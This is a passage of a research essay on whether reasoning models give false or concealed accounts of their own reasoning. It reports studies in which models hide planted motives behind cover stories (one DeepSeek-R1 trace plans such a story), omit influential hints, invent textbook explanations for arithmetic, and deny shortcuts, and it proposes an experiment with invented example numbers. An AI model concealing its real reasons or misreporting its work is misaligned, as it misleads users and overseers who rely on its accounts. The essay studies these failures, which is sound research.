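| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% | 0–80% |

Hao and colleagues conclude that the models conceal what influenced them. The large gap between extreme and plausible reasons could reflect concealment, since a model has more to hide when the reason is hatred of humans. But a model that had lost the planted text would also show a gap, because it would be more likely to guess "too much sugar" than "I hate humans" as the reason Coca-Cola was missing.

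### Whether the models could still see the planted text

The usual software for these models would have removed the planted sentence. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), from the company that hosts many open models, explains that the Qwen3 template finds the latest real user message and strips the reasoning from everything before it. Here that message would be "Why didn't you mention Einstein?", which comes after the planted sentence. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF*, a page offering a copy of the small model, likewise tells developers to leave reasoning out of the conversation history. DeepSeek's own service also leaves it out, and according to its guide, a request that contains earlier reasoning returns an error.

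However, Hao and colleagues may not have used the usual software. To plant a sentence inside the hidden reasoning, they had to control the text the model was continuing, and researchers who assemble that text themselves can easily keep the old reasoning in it. Hao's team doesn't appear to have released code that would show what they did.

Two complete conversations with DeepSeek-R1 give some direct evidence. In one, a clear case of concealment, the hidden reasoning for the follow-up question refers back to leaving Einstein out "purely out of personal resentment toward humanity". The reasoning then rules out revealing this and lays out a cover story about the dates of Einstein's work, which the model gives to the user. Nothing in the visible list would suggest such a motive, so the planted text must have been in the context.

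In the other conversation, the hidden reasoning describes the list as "intentionally provocative" and never mentions hating humans. The model could have inferred that the list was meant to provoke from its visible answer, which named Einstein among the notable omissions. It explained that the list was meant to highlight a wider range of fields. A model without the planted text would be expected to give this explanation, but a model that had the text and ignored it might give it too.

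These conversations may not represent the main experiment. Both began by telling the model that its thinking was private and that users could not see it without permission, and both used a more profane version of the extreme reason. The disclosure quoted near the start, about an "emotionally charged instruction", probably came from the same setup, because it also refers to a private thinking section and to vulgar language, which the standard extreme reason did not contain. It is therefore weak evidence about the other 30,000.

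#### What the disclosure rates imply

The disclosure rates are better evidence. For one request, Qwen3-235B named the extreme reason in 48 of 100 follow-up answers, and even Qwen3-8B named it in 24 of 100 on the request where its rate was highest. Hao and colleagues later changed the reason from hatred of humans to a wish to deceive them, and Qwen3-235B disclosed the new reason 19.6% of the time. A model that had only the question and a list of scientists would be unlikely to guess either motive so often.

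A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *v* be the share of follow-up questions at which the planted text was visible, and *d* the share of those in which the model disclosed the reason. If a model can't name the reason without seeing it, the disclosure rate is

*D* = *v* × *d*.

Since *d* can't exceed 1, *v* must be at least *D*. For Qwen3-235B with plausible reasons, *D* is 0.709, so the text was visible at least 70.9% of the time. If the researchers used the same software for the extreme reasons, then for those

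*d* = 0.179 / *v* ≤ 0.179 / 0.709 ≈ 0.25.

So even if the text was sometimes missing, in at least about three quarters of cases Qwen3-235B failed to disclose an extreme reason that it could see. The same calculation gives a maximum *d* of about 14% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for Qwen3-8B.

These limits are too strict if the models often guessed the plausible reasons, as they might for Coca-Cola. They would also be wrong if the reason sometimes appeared in the visible list, where it would remain after the hidden reasoning was removed. But pseudo-scientific groups are a hard reason to guess for Einstein's absence, and Qwen3-235B named the plausible reason at least 16 times in 100 on every request. The planted text was therefore probably visible to Qwen3-235B, and probably to the other two models if the procedure was the same for all three. This conclusion is least certain for Qwen3-8B, because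 its average disclosure rate for extreme reasons is low enough to come from mistakes by the judge.

Some of the paper's other checks don't settle the question. In one, Hao and colleagues planted nothing and asked "Why did you mention Einstein?" The explanations agreed with at least one reason in the original hidden reasoning in 96.4% to 98.1% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the models can describe their reasoning faithfully when nobody has tampered with it. But a model with no record of its reasoning would probably answer that Einstein developed relativity, and the original reasoning probably mentioned relativity too. In a separate check involving Newton, the disclosure rate was also near 100%. This shows that the judge can recognise a disclosure, but the model could have guessed the reason there too.

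### What counts as a failure to disclose

Even if the planted text was visible throughout, the disclosure rates would make false explanations look more common than they were, partly because the judge counted a disclosure only when the model restated the planted reason and attributed it to its own reasoning. Hao and colleagues chose this strict rule deliberately and describe their rates as lower bounds.

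Everything else counts as non-disclosure, including evasions such as "There are many great scientists to choose from". The reply "I can't see my earlier reasoning, so I don't know" would also count, because it gives no cause and so fits the judge's description of an evasion. If the planted text had been removed, that would have been the most honest reply available. A non-disclosure rate of 99% therefore doesn't mean that 99% of replies gave invented explanations.

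The rule also assumes that the planted reason caused the omission. Each planted passage contained an instruction to avoid the item and a reason for doing so. Qwen3-235B dropped the item about equally often with both kinds of reason (it remained in 8.1% and 7.1% of lists), so the instruction may have caused most of the omissions. In that case, "I decided to leave Einstein out" would be a fairly accurate explanation, but the judge would not count it as a disclosure because it doesn't mention the reason. The reason seems to have mattered more for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item far more often when the reason was only plausible.

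DeepSeek-R1's rates have a further problem. Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 altered runs. The total of 30,000 follow-up answers fits the second description. If it is correct, many of the questions rested on a mistake, because DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of runs with a plausible reason. A model can't disclose why it left out Einstein if Einstein is on the list. If none of those replies counted as disclosures, the rate among real omissions would be about

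35.3% / (1 − 0.436) ≈ 63%,

which is closer to Qwen3-235B's 70.9% than to the published figure. The same correction raises DeepSeek-R1's rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%, so the reluctance to disclose those does not depend on it.

#### Strange and offensive reasons

Companies train their models not to produce hateful text, so a model might avoid repeating the planted reason without having a general tendency to hide its reasoning. To test this, Hao and colleagues softened the planted reason to "I don't really like humans" in one variant and replaced it with the wish to deceive in another.

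| Model | Hatred of humans | Milder dislike of humans | Wish to deceive humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 19.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 3.1% | 2.8% |

The similar disclosure rates are good evidence that shouting and hate speech are not the main cause. They don't show how models treat ordinary reasons, because assistants are also trained not to deceive people. The plausible reasons are the closest the study comes to ordinary ones, and Qwen3-235B disclosed most of them.

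The models also hadn't produced any of these reasons themselves. A model that rereads its history to explain itself might give little weight to a sentence that clashes with the rest of its reasoning and with its usual behaviour. It might more readily report a reason that it produced unaided and has no incentive to hide, such as "I rounded 48 up to 50". We can't tell from the study, because with natural reasoning the researchers only checked whether the explanation matched at least one reason, and most of those reasons would have been easy to guess.

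The instruction about private thinking may have made the problem worse in the conversations that included it. A model that has just been told users can't see its reasoning without permission might treat the reason as confidential. Such rules could cause false accounts on their own.

#### Evidence from inside the model

Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Earlier research had found directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and dishonesty. A higher value along a direction suggests more of the trait.

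Just before the model began its follow-up answer, the average value for sycophancy was +0.250 when the model then withheld the extreme reason and −0.291 when it disclosed the reason. With no planted reason, the average was −0.260. Hao and colleagues argue that the tendency to withhold was present before the model started answering.

That may be right, but the comparison rests on few disclosures. Qwen3-8B disclosed 1.0% of extreme reasons, or about 50 in 5,000 runs, and as many as 24 came from a single request. The difference could partly reflect the particular requests used, although Hao and colleagues say they matched the mix of requests.

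The correlation with sycophancy also does not distinguish concealment from confabulation, since a tendency to please the user could produce either. The direction for dishonesty would be more relevant, but its maximum correlation with the false explanations was weaker (0.41, against 0.56 for sycophancy). Hao and colleagues did not repeat the analysis on the two larger models.

### Cases where the reason was certainly available

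A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the doubt about the context. Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and placed the hostile instruction to avoid Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, the developer's standing instructions or the hidden reasoning. Chat templates normally keep user messages and standing instructions for the whole conversation, so the model could still read an instruction placed in either of those when it was asked the follow-up question.

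When the instruction was in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 replied that it had left Lincoln out because the user had told it to. When the instruction was in the developer's text, it replied that the list favoured presidents who had reshaped the nation's borders or its system of government. The real instruction appeared in its hidden reasoning in the first turn. The false reply is therefore concealment, and restoring dropped reasoning would not have prevented it, because the reason was never dropped. The evidence is one illustrative conversation for each placement of the instruction, in the special setup with private thinking, so it can't show how common such replies are.

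*Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often reasoning models acknowledged the influence of hints in their hidden reasoning and in the visible answer of the same turn. A simple keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%.

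The reasoning was still in the context because the models were completing the same turn. But nobody had asked them to explain themselves, and a short answer that omits a hint isn't necessarily a false account. Keyword counts are also crude, and even two more careful methods of judging the same models' reasoning disagreed by 12.9 percentage points overall (69.7% and 82.6%). The figures show that information in the hidden reasoning often doesn't reach the user, but they don't show that the models would have lied about it if asked.

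Asking a model directly can bring out what its answer hid. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes models trained to add a separate confession after their answer, in which they admit bad behaviour even when the answer conceals it. When a confession fails, according to OpenAI, the model is usually confused about the instructions or unaware of its mistake. Confessions remained effective when the model had produced the original answer without hidden reasoning, so retained reasoning can't fully explain their honesty. Hao and colleagues' models had not been trained to confess, and they had at least some access to the true reason in the conversations where they hid it.

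## What models can report when no reasoning was written down

Models also explain answers that they gave without any hidden reasoning. If such an explanation is false, dropped reasoning can't be the cause, because there was none to drop. The clearest example involves a sum so easy that the model never wrote out any working.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has no hidden reasoning, as it added 36 and 59. The model followed two paths at the same time. One estimated the total at roughly 92, and the other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

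The researchers then asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and it gives 95, but it isn't what the researchers saw the model do.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do sums internally without such guidance, so it developed its own method. Because it learned the two skills separately, nothing would make its explanation match its calculation.

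Keeping earlier reasoning in the context would not have corrected the account, because none had been written down. When the follow-up question arrived, the context contained the sum, the answer and the question. The two paths existed only in the model's activations. In this respect, the model is more like the shoppers with the stockings, who never knew why they chose a pair, than like Henry, who had forgotten his marriage.

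This example covers one sum and one small model, so it doesn't show how often such accounts occur. Anthropic's method also captures only part of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and may have missed some carrying. Still, the example is good evidence that a model can give a confabulated explanation when no reasoning has been dropped.

If a reasoning model wrote "6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1" and used those steps to get its answer, it would leave an accurate record, but written steps can also be false. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote steps that matched what researchers found inside it. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

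### What hidden reasoning leaves out

Hidden reasoning can also omit what decided the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) measured this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and another was fake metadata containing the answer. When a hint influenced the answer, the hidden reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. For more troubling hints, including one that offered the answer through unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

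Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief. Training Claude on hard maths and coding problems, with rewards for correct answers, made it mention the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

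If a user asks one of these models "Why did you choose C?" and its reasoning was retained, the model could read a long argument for C that never mentions the hint. If it repeated that argument, it would report the text correctly but give a false account of its choice. It might do better by rereading the question, because the hint is still in the user's message. The study didn't ask follow-up questions, so it can't show which a model would do.

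Hints like these are artificial, and Anthropic notes that the questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning. On a harder task, a model might need to write a hint down to use it.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without planting anything in the questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, each with one question reversing the other, so that answering "Yes" to both or "No" to both was a contradiction. They asked each of 15 models every question ten times. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River in India was not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it again answered "No", on the grounds that such a comparison was meaningless for places on different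 continents.

The researchers counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards "Yes" or "No" on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini, which has no hidden reasoning and wrote its steps in the answer, met both conditions in 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 met them in 0.37%, or about 18 pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason for up to 1,024 tokens, met them in two pairs.

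These rates measure something different from Anthropic's much higher ones. Anthropic counted omissions only among answers that a hint had influenced, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all their pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore omit most hints that affected it and still very rarely contradict itself on ordinary questions.

Some of the contradictions could also have an innocent explanation. Reversing a question may bring up different facts, which may lead to a different answer, and in that case the written reasoning would be accurate. Arcuschin and colleagues think a hidden bias is more likely, partly because they could detect some of it in the model's activations before the reasoning began. If they are right, retained reasoning would show no sign of the bias.

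### Measurements on newer models

Later models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints that influenced them. *Lie to Me* tested 12 open models, which acknowledged such hints in their hidden reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The rate also varied by type of hint, at 53.9% for hints that appealed to sycophancy and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency. The paper also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may therefore leave out a reason even when that reason is harmless.

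*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to everyday work with agents. It tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions where the context revealed something about the user, such as whether they were liberal or conservative. This information came either in the user's message or from a tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

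Let *F* be the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and *R* the share of those answers whose hidden reasoning states the decision to follow it. The share of all answers that follow the preference with no record of the decision is then

*U* = *F* × (1 − *R*).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 30% of those, *U* is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. To exclude opinions the model would have given anyway, the researchers counted a case only if the same model took no firm position without the information.

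In all 15 models, *R* was lower when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user, and lower for raw material than for a summary. The gap in *R* between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. *U* was higher in every model when the information came from a tool, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. *R* was higher for every model when a second judge model scored it, so the exact levels are uncertain, but the main patterns were the same.

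One scenario concerned a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Suppose an agent reads a user's emails, infers that the user is liberal and recommends voting in favour. If the user asks why, the retained reasoning may contain only arguments about housing and jobs. The emails would normally still be in the context as a tool result, so the model could work out that they had influenced its recommendation. It would be reconstructing that influence, because it never recorded the decision.

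Some computation may leave no readable trace. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that placing meaningless filler, such as a fixed list of animals, before the answer raised some models' accuracy by up to 13 percentage points.

### Disowning a word

A model might be able to report something about its earlier processing that the text doesn't reveal. As it reads its context, it computes activations for every token, and it can use the activations from earlier tokens when it writes later ones.

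*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, they asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident.

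The researchers then repeated the test, but added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations while it read the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now claimed more often that it had meant to say the word. They ran the comparison on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two further controls.

| Pattern added to the activations | How often Opus 4.1 called "bread" an accident |
|---|---|
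| None | Usually |
| "Bread", before the word appeared | Less often |
| An unrelated word, at the same point | Reduced less than by "bread" |
| "Bread", only during the follow-up question | No similar reduction |

The visible text was the same in every row, so it alone can't explain why the replies changed. The model's account of an earlier turn depended on its internal state during that turn. This is the best evidence here that models can have some access to what they did, beyond what they can read in the conversation.

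That access was narrow. It affected whether the model accepted the word as its own, but when the model accepted the word, it made up a reason for having thought of it. In one example, it then judged that reason bizarre and backed away from it.

People can behave similarly. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues reported the first choice-blindness experiments. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most participants didn't notice the switch, and some justified their choice by pointing to details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

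Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people explain their behaviour largely from shared ideas about what usually causes it. As evidence, they noted that people who had only heard about a situation often gave the same explanations as those who had been in it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well, since anyone who learned addition at school could have given it.

### What dropping the reasoning does to activations

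A model has activations only for text in its current context, so if the server leaves out the hidden reasoning from an earlier turn, the model has no activations for that reasoning. Its activations for the visible answer also lose their traces of the reasoning. When the model first wrote "1,200" in the multiplication example, its activations for that number could depend on the rounding that came before. In the next turn, the model recomputes them from a conversation that no longer includes the rounding.

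The server can't avoid this by reusing its saved activations, because they are valid only if all the text before them stays the same. Dropping the reasoning therefore removes both the written evidence and the model's internal evidence. At best, the model could estimate how well "1,200" fits the question.

In the 36 + 59 example, the conversation up to the answer is unchanged, so processing it again should produce practically the same activations, including those from the two paths. Claude still described the school method. A model can therefore have the relevant activations available and fail to use them in its explanation.

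### How reliable the internal evidence is

Lindsey also tested whether models could notice an added concept directly, by telling the model that a thought might be injected and asking whether it detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an added concept.

The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* uses open models to challenge this interpretation. One alternative is that the added pattern just makes a model less confident in answering "No". Lindsey tested this by adding the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "No", and found no increase in "Yes" answers.

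Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the detection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They found that large open models could often detect that something unusual had happened without being able to identify it. The models then tended to name a common, concrete thing, such as an apple. If the same applies to ordinary answers, a model might detect that an earlier reply was odd and still have to invent the reason.

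Training and prompting can make a large difference to how well models detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found no false positives, and the model detected injections best when it acted as the assistant it had been trained to be. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) raised accuracy to 85% with no false positives by training a model on the task, but didn't test whether the training helped with words attributed to the model that it hadn't written.

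In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had added a concept to its earlier context, although its activations contained clear signs that it had detected one. Giving it accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So a model's activations may still contain information that the model denies noticing.

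Outside these experiments, a model can deny writing text for simpler reasons. The UK's AISI, a government body that tests AI models, studied how models react when researchers write part of their output. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text as foreign. In more realistic agent tasks, the reaction also depended on whether the task had succeeded and on hidden formatting quirks. A model that denies writing something may therefore be basing this on the text itself, as an outside reader would.

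#### Changes to a model's own reasoning

A model that could recognise its own reasoning might notice when part of it was missing. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B could tell when their reasoning had been altered. They changed half of the reasoning texts and asked the models which ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

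When the models weren't warned that their reasoning might have been changed, they did no better than chance at spotting changes. With a warning they did slightly better, though often not by a statistically significant margin. Even when the researchers deleted the entire second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were indistinguishable from chance. The models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests that they were looking for anything unusual in the text and had no special familiarity with their own thinking.

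Napa and colleagues then told the models that someone had changed a single step and asked them to find it. On one question set, the models found an irrelevant extra step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but found a deleted step less than 10% of the time. During these tests, the remaining reasoning was still in the context and there had been no new user message. A chat system that drops reasoning partway through a conversation leaves a similar gap, and its users can't count on the model to notice it.

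## Separating dropped reasoning from other causes

Suppose a model finds that 221 is not prime by dividing it by small primes, then tells the user that it noticed a difference of squares. Dropped reasoning could explain this false account, but so could several habits the model may have picked up in training. The reply would look the same in every case, but restoring the earlier reasoning or rewording the question should change it in different ways depending on the cause.

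### Rival causes

Much of the training of reasoning models rewards a correct final answer regardless of method, which gives a model no incentive to describe its method truthfully. A reward for following instructions has the same weakness if the grader can't see the hidden reasoning. Halstead and Westover argue that deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train its o-series models to reason about OpenAI's rules, had this weakness. Suppose a user asks for a particular method and the model reaches an answer by a different one. The model can start again, admit the change, or claim to have used the requested method. The false claim is likely to score best because the grader can't check it.

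By the same argument, lying helps a model only when the skipped work would have led to the same answer. Halstead and Westover noticed that o3-mini gave false assurances about its work more often when a comment in the factoring program wrongly implied that the number was prime. Their later counts for two other models don't show this pattern. In about 30 attempts per prompt, o1-preview gave a false assurance 12 times with such a comment and 15 times without it, and o1 gave one 26 times with the comment and 30 times without it.

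If rewards of this kind cause false accounts, those accounts should be about as common when reasoning is retained as when it is dropped. They should also appear when a model describes its method in the same turn as its answer, and become more common with more such training. o1 did give more false assurances than o1-preview, which, according to Halstead and Westover, had skipped the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. But they acknowledge that o1 may have had other extra training.

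A model may also confabulate an explanation because it tends to agree with the user's assumptions. The question "Which library did you check that with?" implies that the model ran a check, so the model may name a library. If agreement is the cause, the explanation should change with the wording of the question. A researcher could ask "Did you use repeated division?" in one copy of the conversation and "Did you use a difference of squares?" in another. If the model says yes to both, the wording is determining its explanation. Retaining the reasoning would help only if the model then corrected the user.

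A model that usually had a code tool in training may write as if it had one even when it doesn't. That could explain o3's claims about SymPy, but not a false account of mental arithmetic. Errors from this cause should occur in first answers as well as later ones, and become rarer once the developer provides the tool. Restoring the earlier reasoning should make little difference, because the model can already see which tools it has.

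If a model plans to deceive, the plan should be visible in the hidden reasoning it writes before its false account. Such a plan seemed to be visible when o3-mini decided to deny its shortcuts on the factoring program. Halstead and Westover chose that example because it was so blatant, and it involved no dropped reasoning.

A model whose earlier reasoning was dropped can't plan to hide a method it no longer knows, but it can still plan to bluff. For instance, it might write in its new reasoning, "I can't see how I did this, so I'll say I used a difference of squares." Researchers therefore need to read the new reasoning as well as the old. Finding no plan doesn't prove the model was honest, because hidden reasoning can omit what determined the reply.

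### Rules against revealing hidden reasoning

A model that isn't allowed to quote its reasoning might offer a substitute. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) wrote that hidden reasoning is "not exposed to the user or developer except potentially in summarized form". It explained that the text may include unaligned content, such as thoughts about answers that would break the rules, and that it also has competitive reasons for keeping the text private.

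The model can follow this wording without giving a false account. It could give a summary, such as "I tried small primes until 13 worked", or decline to answer. But a model trained to be both discreet and helpful might learn to give a tidy textbook method instead of declining.

The ranking of the rules could add to the problem. Halstead and Westover point out that the Spec's rule against lying had only user-level authority, so developers and users could override it. If a developer writes "Never discuss your reasoning", the model can obey honestly by refusing to answer. But if the developer writes "Always say that you used the standard method", that instruction can conflict with the rule against lying, and it outranks the rule.

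OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on October 29, 2026, organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Saying "I no longer have the working" would fit that aim better than inventing a method.

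Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026) judged the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Neither version shows what a particular model learned, since OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

To test whether a rule against disclosure is making the model's accounts less accurate, a researcher could add "You may describe your earlier reasoning" to the developer's instructions. If so, this permission should make accounts more accurate when the reasoning is retained, but it can't recover a method that was lost when the reasoning was dropped. Because a rule against disclosure matters most when the model has reasoning to withhold, it could hide some of the benefit of retaining that reasoning.

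| Possible cause | Effect of restoring the reasoning | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped reasoning | Clearly fewer false accounts | Accounts follow whatever reasoning is in the context |
| Rewards that ignore the method | Little change | False accounts in the same turn as the answer |
| Agreement with the user | Fewer only if the model corrects users | Accounts follow the wording of the question |
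| Training with absent tools | Little change | Errors concern tools and fade when the tool is available |
| Planned deception | Little change, or more concealment | The new hidden reasoning contains a plan to mislead |
| Rules against disclosure | Little change, or more evasion | Permission to disclose improves accuracy |

### Four copies of one conversation

Transluce proposed comparing models with and without their earlier reasoning, and a few additions would make that test more informative. In the expanded version, a researcher asks a model whether 221 is prime, saves the hidden reasoning *r* and the answer *a*, and makes four copies of the conversation. Each copy ends with the same follow-up question, such as "What method did you use to get that answer?"

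| Copy | Reasoning in the context | What the copy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | The original, *r* | Whether the model reports a method it can read |
| Dropped | None | What the model says without a record |
| Summary | A faithful summary of *r* | Whether the main facts are enough |
| Swapped | *r*′, from another run with the same answer | Whether the account follows the text |

For the swapped copy, *r*′ should use a different method from *r*. If *r* divided by small primes and *r*′ used a difference of squares, a model that relies on the text should now report a difference of squares. As with a wrong compaction summary, that account would be false but not confabulated. The influence of the text can be written as

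*p*(model names division | *r*) − *p*(model names division | *r*′).

If the model always gives the same textbook explanation, this difference is zero. The swapped copy also contains about as much reasoning as the retained one, so it helps rule out the possibility that having any reasoning in the context makes the model more careful.

#### A precedent from research on cost

In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, Hristov (2026) studied whether condensing a model's earlier reasoning makes it reason less later. Open models worked through planning tasks, such as choosing a rescue plan as new information arrived. Hristov then split each conversation into two copies, one with the original reasoning and one with a condensed version written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the copies continued, a check of every field in the two requests confirmed that only the reasoning differed.

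The six models attempted 12 tasks each, and 58 of the 72 resulting conversations passed checks on the model's actions and the accuracy of the condensed text. Three continuations of each copy gave 174 pairs. The model reasoned less after reading the condensed version in 151 of the 172 pairs with comparable lengths. It completed the task in 165 cases with the original reasoning and 166 with the condensed version.

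These results concern length and task success rather than explanations, and Hristov did not include a copy with the reasoning deleted, but the method would suit a test of explanations. Its guarantee covers only the first request after the split, because each copy then gains new text of its own. The follow-up question should therefore come immediately after the split, and the main comparison should use the first reply. By the third question, a difference between copies might come from what the model said in its first explanation.

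#### Checking the summary

A summary can introduce an error. During Hristov's preparations, two condensed texts presented estimated prices as binding quotes and were rejected in review. In the 221 conversation, a summary might read "recognised 13 × 17" when the model had tried one prime after another.

To prevent this, the researcher can give each summary to a reader who hasn't seen the original and ask which method the model used. If the reader gets it wrong, the researcher should exclude all four copies of that conversation before the model answers the follow-up question. Whoever writes the summary shouldn't see that question, because they might include an answer to it in the summary.

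Even careful rewording may remove something useful. When Hristov replaced the reasoning with paraphrases of about the same length, the models' success fell from 68 of 69 cases to 59. If the summary copy produces more false accounts than the retained copy, lost detail or unfamiliar wording could be the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol had also judged the condensed texts it wrote, so independent readers would be better judges. In Hristov's first small check with human readers, two people agreed on only four of six texts.

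### Scoring the replies

A judge compares each reply with the saved reasoning, without knowing which copy produced it. If the model had used repeated division, the four scores would look like this:

- **True:** "I tried small primes until 13 divided it."
- **False:** "I noticed that it was a difference of squares."
- **Admitted gap:** "I can't see my earlier working, but I may have tried small primes."
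- **Evasive:** "There are several ways to show that 221 isn't prime."

Researchers should report all four scores, since false accounts could become rarer only because evasive answers became more common. A statement that the earlier reasoning is unavailable is accurate in the copy where it is missing, but false in the copy where it was retained.

### Controls

The questions should be ones the model answers by different methods in different runs. A question for which the method rarely varies, like the one about Euclid's algorithm, would leave few false accounts to prevent. Researchers can run each candidate question many times and keep those where no single method appears in more than, say, 60% of runs. They should also leave out any run whose saved reasoning doesn't state a method, since the judge would have nothing to compare the reply with.

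Researchers also need to check the text that reaches the model. If the chat template strips the earlier reasoning, the copies of the chat with and without that reasoning will be identical by the time they reach the model. With an open model, researchers can save the final text and compare the two copies. Hristov deleted extra fields in which the original reasoning might have survived, and used only services where the models demonstrably used earlier reasoning.

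A similar check is to insert a random word into the reasoning in a spare conversation and ask the model to repeat it. The model should succeed if the reasoning was retained and fail if it was dropped. Neither this check nor swapping in reasoning from another run is possible when a company encrypts the reasoning, so open models suit the full experiment better. Short conversations are also safer. According to the October 2025 Model Spec, ChatGPT cuts long conversations down to fit, and users may not know which parts the model can still see.

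#### Training under different retention rules

A model trained without reasoning from earlier turns may not have learned to use it when a researcher puts it back. The model could then give as many false accounts with the reasoning as without it, even though the reasoning contained the answer. A model trained with its earlier reasoning could instead be unusually disrupted when a researcher removes that reasoning.

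The best control would be to train two versions of the same model that differ only in whether earlier reasoning was retained, then test each version with and without that reasoning. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 would not work as well because they differ in many ways besides their defaults.

#### Telling the model what is missing

A fifth copy could drop the reasoning and add a notice to the developer's instructions: "The hidden reasoning from earlier turns has been removed." The notice contains no information about how the model tested 221. If the model then admits the gap instead of giving a false account, it could have done so all along but needed a prompt.

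Any mention of earlier reasoning might make a model more careful, so one version of the retained copy should include a matching notice that the reasoning is available.

### An invented example

Suppose the experiment uses 200 conversations. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Copy | True | False | Admitted gap | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 60 (30%) | 100 (50%) | 24 (12%) | 16 (8%) |
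| Retained | 116 (58%) | 60 (30%) | 4 (2%) | 20 (10%) |

False accounts are 20 percentage points less common with retained reasoning. Because each conversation appears in both rows, the researcher can also look at the pairs. Say that the account was false in both copies of 45 conversations, only in the dropped copy of 55, only in the retained copy of 15, and in neither copy of 85. With *b* = 55, *c* = 15 and *n* = 200, the difference and its standard error are

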